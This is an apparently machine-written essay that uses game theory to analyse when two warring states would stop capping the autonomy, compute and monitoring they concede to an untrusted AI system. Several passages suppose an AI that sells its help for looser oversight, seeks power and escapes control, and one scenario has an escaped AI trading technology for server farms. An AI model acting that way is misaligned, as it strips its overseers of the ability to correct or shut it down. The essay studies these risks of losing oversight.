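# Why restraint between enemies fails near defeat, and what this means for keeping AI under oversight

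## How enemies sustain restraint, and what it would mean for AI

Restraint between enemies means holding back from a step that would help one's own side now. It can last without trust or treaties, as long as each side expects to face the other again and fears what the other would then do. Game theorists have worked out these conditions in some detail. The conditions matter for how much two enemies at war would each hand over to a powerful AI system that neither can trust, a problem no warring sides have yet faced in full.

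### Two bidders for one AI system

Suppose two equally strong states, North and South, are at war, and both want the help of the same AI system. (Each is a faction, a word that covers any state, government, army or armed movement on one side of a conflict.) The system can find holes in the enemy's computer networks and plan operations faster than any general staff. It is also untrusted, meaning that nobody can verify its goals and it may seek power for itself. Both governments therefore keep it under oversight, so that people can monitor, correct and limit it, and shut it down. But the system gives its best work to whoever offers the most in return, and each side can offer many concessions, which are rewards such as more autonomy, more computing power, access to more networks or looser monitoring.

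It makes little difference if each government runs its own copy of the AI. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which mathematically models bargains between people and AI systems, copies of the same AI may bargain as a single party.

North moves first and lets the system run cyber operations without a human approving each one. South, afraid of falling behind, does the same and adds a data centre. North then drops some of its monitoring. Each step makes sense to the faction that takes it, because one more concession seems less dangerous than an enemy with the system's full help. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models the reverse case, in which several AIs bid for humanity as a partner, and the bids rise until the winner is no better off than if it had lost. Two human factions bidding for an AI would likewise give away roughly everything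 its help was worth to them.

Arms races have the same structure. *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) models two countries that buy weapons to claim a disputed resource, each getting a share equal to its fraction of all the weapons. If they play once and then settle, each spends a quarter of the resource's value on arms and they still split it evenly, so each gains a quarter when it could have had half. Unlike money spent on weapons, which is simply lost, a concession goes to a third party that may later use it against North, South or both, and may refuse to give it back.

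The closest published version of this scenario is in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, where the researcher Carl Shulman described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. An AI that has escaped control offers technology to states that lag behind, in return for server farms and robot factories that the AI would run. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman replied that the AI could turn to others, so a government that refused would risk the leading powers pulling further ahead or somebody else taking the deal. Shulman's factions are leaders and laggards, while North and South are equals in a war, but the pressure to accept is the same.

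Both would do better under a concession cap, a limit on what each rival will concede, which they could keep without signing anything. Firms in some markets keep prices up in a similar way, by watching one another. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) defines tacit collusion as the ability of a few firms to coordinate without explicit agreement, raising prices or profits at the consumer's expense. North and South are buyers, so a pact between employers is a closer parallel. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive…*, Apple and Google had agreed by 2006 not to cold-call each other's staff, and Apple kept Google on an internal "Do Not Call List". Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar had similar arrangements with one or the other. These pacts were explicit, but they worked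 as a tacit cap would. The companies stopped bidding against each other, and their engineers missed out on better offers.

US guidelines of January 2025, quoted in the law firm McCarter & English's *Antitrust Guidelines for Worker Related Business Practices* (2025), warn that wage-fixing and no-poach agreements can lead to criminal charges. A concession cap is morally different. It gives the AI system less autonomy and computing power than open bidding would, but it benefits both factions, the people they govern, and every neutral country that would otherwise have to live next to an AI system outside anyone's control. If the cap fails, all of them bear the risk, including the neutral countries, which never received the AI system's military help.

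### The prisoner's dilemma

A cartel cannot sue a member who cheats, and no court can enforce a cap on two states at war, so a cap holds only if each side finds it worth keeping. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual tool for analyzing when that happens. Two players each choose between restraint and defection, which here means exceeding the cap. The table gives conventional payoffs, with North's first.

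| | South keeps the cap | South exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **North exceeds it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If South keeps the cap, North gets 5 by exceeding it and only 3 by keeping it. If South exceeds the cap, North gets 1 by exceeding it too and 0 by keeping it. So North exceeds the cap whatever it expects South to do. South reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3.

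Whether these payoffs are right depends on how leaders see the risk. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, also uses a prisoner's dilemma for a defence minister who is negotiating limits on autonomous weapons with a rival state, and whose best outcome is to press ahead alone. But it treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers restraint as long as the other restrains too. A government that truly believed a freed AI system would overthrow it would be in something like a stag hunt, and would need little enforcement to keep to the cap. The prisoner's dilemma fits leaders who think they can manage the risk, or who want the system's help badly enough to accept the risk. It is the harder case, and probably the more realistic one in a war.

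The answer changes if North and South face the same choice every month, with no known end. Each player then values future payoffs using a discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each month of delay. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next month is worth 9 now. δ is lower for a leader who is impatient or who doubts that there will be a next month.

Now let both follow a harsh rule: keep the cap until somebody exceeds it, then exceed it for ever after. Game theorists call this permanent retaliation the grim trigger. A faction that always keeps the cap collects

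3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A faction that breaks it today gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the cap is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Cheating gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in every later round, so restraint holds only if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 points and cheating 14. At δ = 0.3, cheating is worth more, about 5.4 points to 4.3. If a bidding war hurt less, so that mutual defection gave each side 2 points instead of 1, the threshold would rise from one half to two thirds. A bigger prize for cheating alone would also raise it, and an AI system whose help could decide the war is a very big prize.

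This is one instance of what game theorists call the folk theorem. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give a simple version in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*. It starts from an equilibrium of the game played once, where no player gains by changing course alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain forever any outcome they all prefer to the equilibrium, because each threatens to return to the equilibrium for good if anyone strays. The threat is credible because, once both sides are defecting, neither gains by being the only one to stop.

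The argument depends on three conditions. First, the game must continue. In the course notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, players who know when the game will end defect from the first round. Second, the players must be able to see breaches, which is difficult here because a government can quietly loosen the monitoring inside a data centre without causing any visible damage. Third, the punisher must survive, because nobody fears retaliation from a state that will soon be gone. A war that one side is losing strains all three conditions.

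Even where the conditions hold, the folk theorem shows that restraint is possible, not that it will happen. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that almost any behaviour over a finite stretch of an endlessly repeated game is consistent with equilibrium. North and South could outbid each other for ever and still be in equilibrium. Caro-Burnett and colleagues ask why lasting disarmed peace is rare among states, which ought to be ideal subjects for the theorem because they are few and long-lived, with strong reasons to plan ahead and the staff to do it. Part of their answer is that a victor may be able to wipe out the loser for good.

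### Truces between the trenches

The best-known attempt to find this logic in a real war concerns the Western Front of 1914–18. In *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, a chapter from a 1984 book, the political scientist Robert Axelrod drew on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of soldiers' diaries and letters. Battalions of about a thousand men faced each other across a few hundred yards, often for long periods, and in many places they stopped trying to kill each other. Axelrod argues that this was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Shooting to kill was always the better choice in the short run, because it weakened an enemy who might attack later, but both battalions preferred a quiet sector to steady mutual killing.

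The truces often began by accident. Both sides ate at the same hours, or rain made fighting impossible and the quiet outlasted the rain. Either army could easily have shelled the other's ration carts, but each knew it would then go hungry itself. Commanders court-martialled soldiers for open agreements, so the arrangements became tacit. The men also deliberately showed that they could hit back. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. One British officer wrote that his men seldom used rifle grenades because three came back for every one they sent. Battalions changed places about every eight days, and the men leaving explained the local rules to the newcomers.

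Headquarters on both sides hated this restraint but could not tell which soldiers were missing on purpose. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever its superiors wanted proof that it had patrolled. Commanders then began ordering raids on enemy trenches, which soldiers could not fake because each raid produced either prisoners or casualties. After a raid, neither side knew what to expect. Retaliation no longer died down, and in Axelrod's account the system collapsed.

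The philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, use Ashworth's book to question how well the theory explains the truces. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. They arose overwhelmingly between non-elite units, and breaches were common well before the raids, though two players who simply answer like with like should never have a breach. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, goes further and denies that the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire made them safer immediately. In a post for the politics site Good Authority, he wrote that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get them to shoot.

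Gelman's objection matters a good deal for a concession cap. If soldiers gained nothing immediate by shooting, they had little reason to break the truces, so the truces are weak evidence about rivals who each have a strong reason to cheat. The trenches still show that enemies can set a tacit limit without talking, enforce it and pass it on to strangers. But the men who did this were at the bottom of the army, and Axelrod grants that for the high commands the war was close to zero-sum. The Allies reckoned that equal losses would exhaust Germany first, so they counted an even exchange of deaths as a gain. Governments and high commands would decide what to offer an AI system, and in Axelrod's case they were the ones who broke the truces.

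### No cap on record

No one has observed a concession cap between warring states, or documented two enemies bargaining with one AI system as North and South do. If anything, the war in Ukraine suggests that enemies match each other rather than hold back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) uses the war as an example of two sides under overwhelming pressure to keep up with each other's drones.

Diplomacy has not produced much either. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain signed a non-binding list of principles, such as human responsibility for weapons and clear chains of command, but the United States and China did not (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want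 to bind themselves while their adversaries remained free. By the end of the month, 40 countries had signed, according to the Singapore institute RSIS (2026), compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's document. Such principles also fall short of limiting what a state may offer to an AI system.

The evidence on whether a cap would survive a losing war is therefore indirect. It comes from laboratory games with people, simulations with AI models, statistics on past wars, case histories of factions near defeat, and the record of human oversight of military AI in recent fighting.

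## Theory: last rounds, short futures and losers' gambles

A faction that is losing a war can have at least three reasons to break a mutual restraint. It may know when the war will end and be able to break the restraint too late for anyone to retaliate. It may doubt that it will still exist when the retaliation comes. Or its leader may be in so much trouble that he or she has almost nothing to lose from a reckless step. All three tend to hold at once near defeat, but they rest on different assumptions and lead to different predictions about which side breaks the restraint first and what might stop it.

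### A known last round

North and South face the same monthly payoffs as before. Each gets 3 if both keep the concession cap and 1 if both exceed it. If only one exceeds it, that side gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose both now know that an armistice will begin in exactly five months, and that afterwards neither can reward or punish the other. For simplicity, a point in month five counts as much as a point today. If both keep the cap throughout, each gets 15.

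Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working out the last round first and then moving back one round at a time. In month five, there is no later month in which to punish anyone, so the game is a one-off prisoner's dilemma and both sides exceed the cap. In month four, both sides know they will exceed the cap in month five whatever they do now, so only month four's payoffs count and both exceed it again. The same reasoning applies to months three, two and one, so each side finishes with 5 points.

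This backward spread of defection is called unraveling. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) states the argument for any finite number of rounds and calls the outcome "clearly and dramatically inefficient".

Most of the damage comes from each side anticipating that the other will break the cap. If North broke the cap in month four, and South would otherwise have kept it in month five, North would gain 2 points and then lose 2. The immediate gain therefore gives North a reason to break the cap only in the last month. North can decide to break it in month five by considering only its own payoffs. To break it in month four, North must expect South to break it in month five. To break it in month three, North must also believe that South expects North to break it in month five, and each earlier month requires another belief about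 what the other side expects. Two governments that think only a step or two ahead would keep the cap for three months and then drop it. Game theorists call this late drop an endgame effect, and it is much milder than complete unraveling.

The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that once the game repeats, even with a known end, defecting every round is no longer the best reply to every strategy the other side might use. If South naively follows the grim trigger to the end, North does best by keeping the cap for four months and breaking it in the fifth, which earns it 17 points. Breaking it from the start would earn only 9.

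### Replies to backward induction

Theorists have spent decades looking for ways to avoid this unraveling, partly because people in experiments often cooperate for a while before the end. The simplest is to make the end uncertain. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Dynamic Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) gives a condition which, for the payoffs used here, means that restraint holds if each side, in every month, expects at least one more month on average, because one month of punishment cancels the gain from a breach. If the war lasts exactly five months, the number remaining runs 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The condition fails only in the last month, but that is enough to start the unraveling. If the war instead has an even chance of ending each month, the expected number remaining is always one, which is just enough for restraint to hold, however long the war has already lasted.

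Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma…*, proved that a tiny departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible. (Something is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on.) But Milchtaich and Weiss note in a later version of their paper, *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, that Neyman's construction needs some chance, however small, that the game goes on for an arbitrarily long time. If both sides know that the war cannot outlast a certain date, that date acts as a last round. Still, few factions near defeat can name the month in which they will fall, so the last-round mechanism in its pure form is probably less common in war than textbooks suggest.

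Kreps and colleagues keep the end date fixed but make North unsure what kind of opponent it faces. North sees a small chance that South is a committed reciprocator that plays tit-for-tat, keeping the cap in the first month and then copying what North did the month before. In the worst case, a South that is not a reciprocator exceeds the cap every month. North can start by keeping the cap, give up if South does not do the same, and exceed it in month five regardless. This earns North 17 points against a reciprocator and 4 against a South that always exceeds the cap. Exceeding the cap from the start earns 9 and 5. Restraint is therefore the better opening if the chance that South is a reciprocator is more than one in nine.

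An opportunistic South can make the same calculation. It gains by passing itself off as a reciprocator, so it keeps the cap until near the end, and so does North. A single breach shows North that South is an opportunist, and from then on both defect. Even if North knows this before any breach, both can go on pretending as long as South is unsure that North knows.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here and a 10 percent chance of a reciprocator, their formula rules out defection only while more than 63 rounds remain, and even that applies only to equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. At one round a month, 63 rounds would last longer than the First World War. They warn that the limit is loose,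 and in one of their examples it allows ten rounds of defection where there should be one. So the result makes restraint in a short war plausible without guaranteeing it. In another version, each side thinks the other might prefer mutual restraint, but restraint lasts only if each also expects the other to restrain itself.

Another reply applies when the last round can end badly in more than one way. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved that, under weak conditions, players in a long enough finitely repeated game can come close to any average payoff that is feasible and gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma does not meet these conditions because it has only one equilibrium. But suppose North and South could either exceed the cap or take the much more extreme step of freeing the AI system altogether. If both free it,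 each gets −2. A side that does not free it when the other does gets −3, and neither side gains by freeing it first. A single month now has two equilibria, one in which both sides only exceed the cap and one in which both free the system.

Suppose the war has two months left. Both sides keep the cap in the first month. In the second, both exceed it moderately if neither cheated in the first, and free the system if either did. Cheating in the first month gains 2 points but loses 3 in the second, so restraint holds in the first month even though both sides know the end date. It holds because each side can threaten to make the last month worse than it would otherwise be. That threat doesn't restrain a faction that expects annihilation whatever it does, because it has no better outcome to lose.

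Milchtaich and Weiss themselves reply that cooperation may change what the players want. In their model, each month of unbroken restraint makes a player care less about its own payoff and more about the average of both players' payoffs. Suppose the weight on its own payoff shrinks to 60 percent of its previous value each month. Being the only one to break the cap is worth 5 points in month one, then 4, 3.4, 3.04 and finally 2.82 in month five. Keeping the cap is still worth 3, so neither side wants to cheat in month five and backward induction cannot start. If the weight shrinks only to 70 percent each month, breaking the cap is still worth 3.10 in month five, and the whole arrangement fails.

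War more often makes two governments hostile to each other than fond of each other. But Milchtaich and Weiss have another version in which the players only need to learn, month by month, that they gain less from cheating than they thought. Something like that could happen here if people working with the AI system under tight monitoring kept finding signs that freeing it would be dangerous.

A cap could also look safe at the start and end of the game and still break in the middle. Suppose a one-sided breach is worth 8 points in each of the first four months but only 2 in the last, when the danger has become obvious. Cheating in month one gains 5 points but then loses 8 over the following four months, and cheating in month five gains nothing. Cheating in month three, however, gains 5 points and loses only 4. Once both sides see that restraint will fail in month three, they have less reason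 to keep it before then.

Two proposals from 2026 take different routes. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) replaces backward induction with a theory in which a player cannot treat the last round as special. Whoever becomes less willing to follow the grim trigger in the last month becomes equally less willing in all the earlier ones. Full restraint is then an equilibrium if

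(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R),

where H is the number of rounds, R the payoff from mutual restraint, P the payoff from mutual defection and T the payoff from cheating alone. With 3, 1 and 5, that requires at least three rounds, and a five-month war qualifies. This might describe a ministry that runs on standing rules. It is a poor description of a cabinet meeting in a bunker, which knows very well that this month differs from the others.

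In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) change what the players have at stake rather than how they reason. Each month a player may place a deposit with a neutral intermediary, who returns the total at the end unless the player has cheated. If North and South each deposited 0.6 points a month, each would have 2.4 at stake by the start of month five, more than the 2 it could gain by cheating. Salizzoni and colleagues show that two or three rounds can be enough for such a scheme to work in a prisoner's dilemma. Only the intermediary has to commit itself. But a government that expects to fall before the refund date will not care much about the refund.

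### A short future

The next mechanism can operate even when a faction has no idea when the war will end, because the faction may still doubt that it will survive until next month. Political scientists call the influence of expected later rounds on present choices the "shadow of the future". A faction in danger gives those rounds less weight, just as an impatient one does.

The arithmetic is simple multiplication. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, notes that in standard repeated games only the product of the discount for impatience and the chance of survival matters. (Pei's own model is an exception, because its players meet strangers and can erase bad marks from their records, but two enemies at war know each other well enough.)

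South values next month at 0.9 of this month. If it has a 60 percent chance of surviving until then, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. That is just above the threshold of one half for these payoffs, so restraint holds, with keeping the cap worth 6.5 points and breaking it 6.2. If the chance of survival drops to 50 percent, the discount factor falls to 0.45 and South does better by breaking the cap, which is now worth 5.8 points, than by keeping it, which is worth 5.5. The two choices are worth the same when the chance of survival is about 56 percent a month.

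These sums assume that destruction ends all payoffs, good and bad, and that breaking the cap does not improve South's chances of survival. The second assumption favors restraint, since a losing faction would want the AI system's help mainly to survive.

A faction with a 56 percent chance of surviving each month has about a 3 percent chance of lasting half a year, so if the example's payoffs were right, this mechanism would matter only in the last weeks before a collapse. At least two things could make it matter earlier, and both seem likely with an AI system. One is a larger gain from cheating. If cheating alone were worth 9 points, the threshold would be 0.75 and South would need an 83 percent chance of surviving each month for restraint to hold. The other is slow detection. A round lasts as long as it takes the enemy to notice a breach and respond, and North might need six months to discover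 that South had loosened the monitoring in a data centre. South would then benefit from cheating for six months before North responded. With the original payoffs, restraint would hold only if South's chance of survival were about 99 percent a month, so it would fail even for a faction in quite modest danger.

A government that expects a short future also gives less weight to the danger from the AI system itself. At an effective discount factor of 0.54 a month, a disaster one year away counts for less than a thousandth as much as one today. A government that believed the system would turn on its users in a year or so might free it anyway.

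So far South's odds have stayed constant. If they are falling and both sides can see it, a short future starts to resemble a known last round. Suppose South's chance of survival is 60 percent now but will be 50 percent next month. Today's odds are still above 0.54, but that is no longer enough to keep the cap in place, because the 0.54 figure assumed that restraint would continue, and both sides now know that South will break the cap next month.

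North, which is winning and in no danger, then has good reason to break the cap first. If it waits, it gets 3 points this month and 1 next month. If it breaks the cap now, while South is still keeping it, it gets 5 and then 1. South can foresee this too, so neither side has grounds to expect restraint even this month. South's weakness destroys the cap, but an observer might well see North break it first.

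North will seldom be certain, though. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, study players who do not know how patient the other is. Full cooperation under the grim trigger requires each player to be patient enough and to think it likely enough that the other will cooperate. The other's willingness depends on what it believes about the first player, and so on. A false rumour that South is about to collapse could therefore break the cap. So could a false belief in South that North had heard such a rumour.

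However, Maor and Solan also find that a more patient player needs less assurance that the other side will cooperate, because it loses more if cooperation fails. With the payoffs used here and a discount factor of 0.9, North should keep the cap if it sees even a 6 percent chance that South will follow the grim trigger rather than simply defect. A secure and patient winner should therefore hardly ever strike first, provided the loser will survive to reciprocate. If North's gains from mutual restraint end when South falls, and South has a 60 percent chance of surviving each month, North should use a discount factor of 0.54 as well, and the assurance it needs rises to 74 percent. The stronger side's case for striking first thus depends heavily on whether it expects to keep dealing with the weaker one.

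### The gamble for resurrection

In the first two mechanisms, a faction cheats because future punishment no longer deters it. The third, the gamble for resurrection, would arise even without future punishment or mutual restraint. In it, a leader chooses between a safe course that almost certainly ends in ruin and a risky one that might not.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace the problem to the way citizens control their leaders. Citizens usually know much less about a foreign war than their government does. They cannot tell whether a decision was sensible when the leader made it, so they judge by how the war turns out. The threat of removal after a defeat discourages leaders from starting foolish wars. But a leader who is already losing will be removed if the war stops now, so he keeps fighting a war that well-informed citizens would end.

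South's president can now choose whether to free the AI system from oversight. Victory is worth 10 to the president. Ordinary defeat, which means prison or worse, is worth 0, as is a catastrophe in which the system escapes everyone's control. If the president keeps the system under oversight, South has a 5 percent chance of winning. If the president frees the system, the chance of winning rises to 15 percent, but there is a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and a 45 percent chance of ordinary defeat.

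- Caution: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5
- Freeing the system: 0.15 × 10 = 1.5

The gamble is worth three times as much. The 40 percent chance of catastrophe does not enter the calculation because catastrophe is no worse for the president than defeat, so the result would be the same if that chance were 85 percent.

Next, let ordinary defeat leave the president something worth 3, perhaps a quiet retirement abroad.

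- Caution: 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.35
- Freeing the system: 0.15 × 10 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.40 × 0 = 2.85

Caution is now the better choice, even though the battlefield hasn't changed and the AI system is as useful and as dangerous as before. The two choices are equally good when defeat is worth 2 to the president, a fifth of the value of victory. The risk of catastrophe now matters too. With defeat worth 3, the gamble would be better than caution only if that risk were below about 23 percent.

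Citizens may prefer caution even though the president, who expects prison, takes the gamble. If they value victory at 10, ordinary defeat at 3 and an escaped AI system at −10, caution is worth 3.35 to them and the gamble −1.15.

Silber (2021) gives a peacetime example. In a student stock-picking contest run by the broker TD Ameritrade, each team started with an imaginary $500,000, and the team with the highest profit after a month won a cash prize. Losses cost the students nothing. The 2015 winners knew nothing about finance and, their captain said, "basically just decided to be as risky as possible." They finished with $1.3 million and beat 475 other entrants.

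In Downs and Rocke's model, leaders know more than their citizens do. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders may gamble even when everybody has the same information. The leaders in their model care only about staying in power, which requires the backing of more than half of a group of supporters. Each supporter is more likely to back the leader when the war goes well. Suppose there are 200 supporters, and each backs the leader with a probability equal to the country's share of the disputed prize. By Goemans and Fey's formula, a leader who settles for a certain 40 percent share has about an 8 percent chance of staying in office. An even gamble between a 20 percent share and a 60 percent share gives the country the same 40 percent on average, but it raises the leader's chance to about 46 percent.

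For a leader who is winning, gambling has the opposite effect. With a guaranteed 60 percent share, the chance of staying is 92 percent, and an even gamble between 40 and 80 percent cuts it to 54 percent. A leader with the same temperament would therefore be reckless when losing and careful when winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a loosely similar result. Falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe option, and their measured taste for risk did not predict their choices.

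Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany in the winter of 1916–17. They argue that its leaders were so desperate for an adequate peace that they launched unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain knew how dangerous the submarines were but still would not offer terms that might have removed Germany's need to gamble.

In Goemans and Fey's model, the winner can sometimes prevent the gamble by offering a settlement that the losing leader prefers to it. The war goes on when the winner is unwilling to concede that much. North might therefore protect the concession cap better by making defeat bearable for South's president than by threatening to retaliate, because a president who already expects the worst has little to fear from another threat. North also can't easily undo the gamble once South has taken it. In the model, each side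 can add risk to the outcome but can't remove the risk that the other has added, and a freed AI system would be an extreme case of that.

### What each mechanism predicts

In a collapsing state, all three mechanisms make defection more likely, so a breach on the eve of defeat is weak evidence for any one of them. Their predictions differ when the end date, the faction's survival and the leader's own fate are not linked.

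| | Who breaks restraint | When | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Either side, winning or losing | Shortly before a date both know, and earlier if both look further ahead | Doubt about the date |
| Short future | The endangered side, or the stronger side if it sees this coming | When the endangered side's odds of survival fall below a threshold | Better odds, or faster detection of breaches |
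| Gamble for resurrection | The losing side, if defeat would ruin its leader | When caution no longer offers the leader enough | A tolerable defeat for the leader |

An armistice with a fixed date, agreed between two secure states, is the clearest test of whether a known last round undermines restraint. Neither side is in danger and neither leader is desperate, so neither short futures nor losers' gambles would explain a breach. If restraint breaks down on both sides as the date approaches, backward induction is the likely explanation. If restraint lasts until the final day or two, the two sides are probably not reasoning back very far from the last round.

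Many states survive a defeat that ruins their leaders. In that case, the gamble for resurrection predicts a breach of restraint and a short future does not, at least if the leader decides on behalf of the state. When a faction faces destruction but its leader has a safe place to go, the leader has no personal reason to gamble, but a short future predicts a breach by anyone who still acts for the faction.

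The kind of step a faction takes also helps distinguish the two explanations. A faction with a short future will take any step that brings a quick gain, preferably a safe one, such as a small, secret loosening of oversight that brings immediate military help. A leader gambling for resurrection needs a chance of reversing the whole war and will accept a worse result on average to get it. If a losing government passes up several modest breaches that would have helped at once, then stakes everything on one move that is unlikely to work, gambling is the better explanation.

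If the winning side breaks restraint first, that counts against the losers' gamble as an explanation, because a side that is comfortably ahead has good reason to avoid risk. A known last round could still explain the breach, and so could a short future if the winner acted because it expected the loser to cheat. Letters and minutes could settle which explanation is right, since a known last round would have the winner worrying about a date and a short future would have it worrying about the enemy's collapse.

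Restraint that lasts until defeat is harder to interpret. The loser may have expected to survive, its leader may have had a tolerable way out, or the forbidden step may have offered no advantage. If none of that is true, and the loser could have broken the restraint but chose not to, something other than these payoffs held it back.

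## Theory: why patience can cause war when losers are eliminated

A secure and patient winner has little reason to break a restraint first if the loser will survive to retaliate. But patience can give the winner a reason to break it if the loser will be eliminated, meaning defeated so completely that it can never punish or bargain again. The winner then faces no retaliation and keeps the whole prize for good, which is worth more to a faction the more it cares about the future.

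### A prize that lasts

Suppose North and South share an income of 100 a round, 50 each. Either can start a war to the finish, which costs both of them one round's income. The winner then collects 100 in every later round and the loser gets nothing. North is stronger and would win with probability 0.7, so it can expect 70 a round after the war. With a discount factor of δ, its two choices are worth

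- Sharing: 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ)
- War: 0 + 70δ + 70δ² + … = 70δ/(1 − δ)

War is worth more to North than sharing when 70δ is more than 50, which means a discount factor δ above about 0.71. At 0.5, sharing is worth 100 to North and war only 70. At 0.9, sharing is worth 500 and war 630. Patience therefore makes North attack here, although the same discount factor of 0.9 made restraint worth twice as much as cheating in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

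For a concession cap, "war" means any breach large enough to eliminate the enemy, such as freeing an AI system that can disable all of South's command networks at once. The earlier game still describes a breach that leaves South able to respond.

Economists noticed this reversal in the 1990s. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found that rivals in their model of conflict wasted more resources when they valued the future more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, explained that a side that settles peacefully gives up its chance of a permanent advantage. Tingley reached a similar result for rivals whose bargaining strength is about to change. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, confirmed the effect in a laboratory.

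### Why the weaker side cannot always buy peace

South could offer North more than half. At a discount factor of 0.9, war is worth 630 to North and 270 to South, for a total of 900, while peace is worth a total of 1,000. Any split that gave North between 63 and 73 a round would leave both better off than fighting.

Fighting is costly, so rational leaders should be able to find a settlement that both sides prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they sometimes can't, and makes this the central puzzle about war. His two main explanations are private information, which leaders have reasons to misrepresent, and commitment problems, where a deal fails because both sides know that one of them will later have reason to break it.

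Suppose South's chance of winning a war will rise from 30 to 70 percent next round and stay there. North can get 630 by attacking now. South can hand over all 100 available this round, but from next round it will be able to get 630 for itself by fighting. The future will then be worth 1,000, so South will leave North at most 370, which is worth 333 today at a discount factor of 0.9. South's best credible offer is therefore 433, and North attacks. South would promise more, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong. If both sides were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.7, South could credibly offer 219 and war would bring North only 163, so they could stay at peace.

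*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general condition for bargaining to break down between two sides that are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Each side can use force to lock in an expected share, but fighting destroys some of the benefits. The balance of power also changes over time. Bargaining breaks down when the change in one side's power from one round to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the value of South's option to fight rises by 297, while not fighting saves only 100.

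Powell also describes a cause of war that doesn't require a change in power. Suppose North and South are equally strong, and each spends 15 of its 50 on arms every round to deter the other, which leaves 35. War uses up one round's income, and each side has an even chance of winning. The winner then has 100 a round and needs no arms. War is therefore worth 50δ/(1 − δ) to each side and peace 35/(1 − δ), so they will fight if their discount factor, δ, is above 0.7. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. In a letter that Powell quotes, he told his secretary of state that the cost of deterrence, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States kept paying for deterrence, so this incentive to fight does not always lead to war.

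### Wiseman's theorem

In the commitment problem above, one side is rising and the other falling. Wiseman (2017), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, proved a stronger result, that under certain conditions patient firms cannot collude at all, even when their fortunes go up and down with no long-run trend in anyone's favour. He calls this an "anti-folk theorem" because under the folk theorem patient firms can sustain collusion.

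Everyone can see each firm's financial strength, which changes partly by chance and partly with profits. A firm that earns too little for too long may go bankrupt, and a bankrupt firm never returns. Any firm can start a price war by charging nothing until either it or all its rivals are ruined. The stronger firm is more likely to survive.

A price war lasts a limited time, so its losses hardly matter to a very patient firm. By starting one, the firm can expect roughly the monopoly profit multiplied by its chance of winning. It can also wait to start the war until it is at its strongest and its rivals are at their weakest. If two firms would each have a 70 percent chance of winning at their best moment, each can count on about 70 percent of the monopoly profit. To keep both from starting a war, a cartel would have to pay them a combined 140 percent of the monopoly profit, which is impossible.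 At least one firm must therefore go bankrupt before both have reached their best moment.

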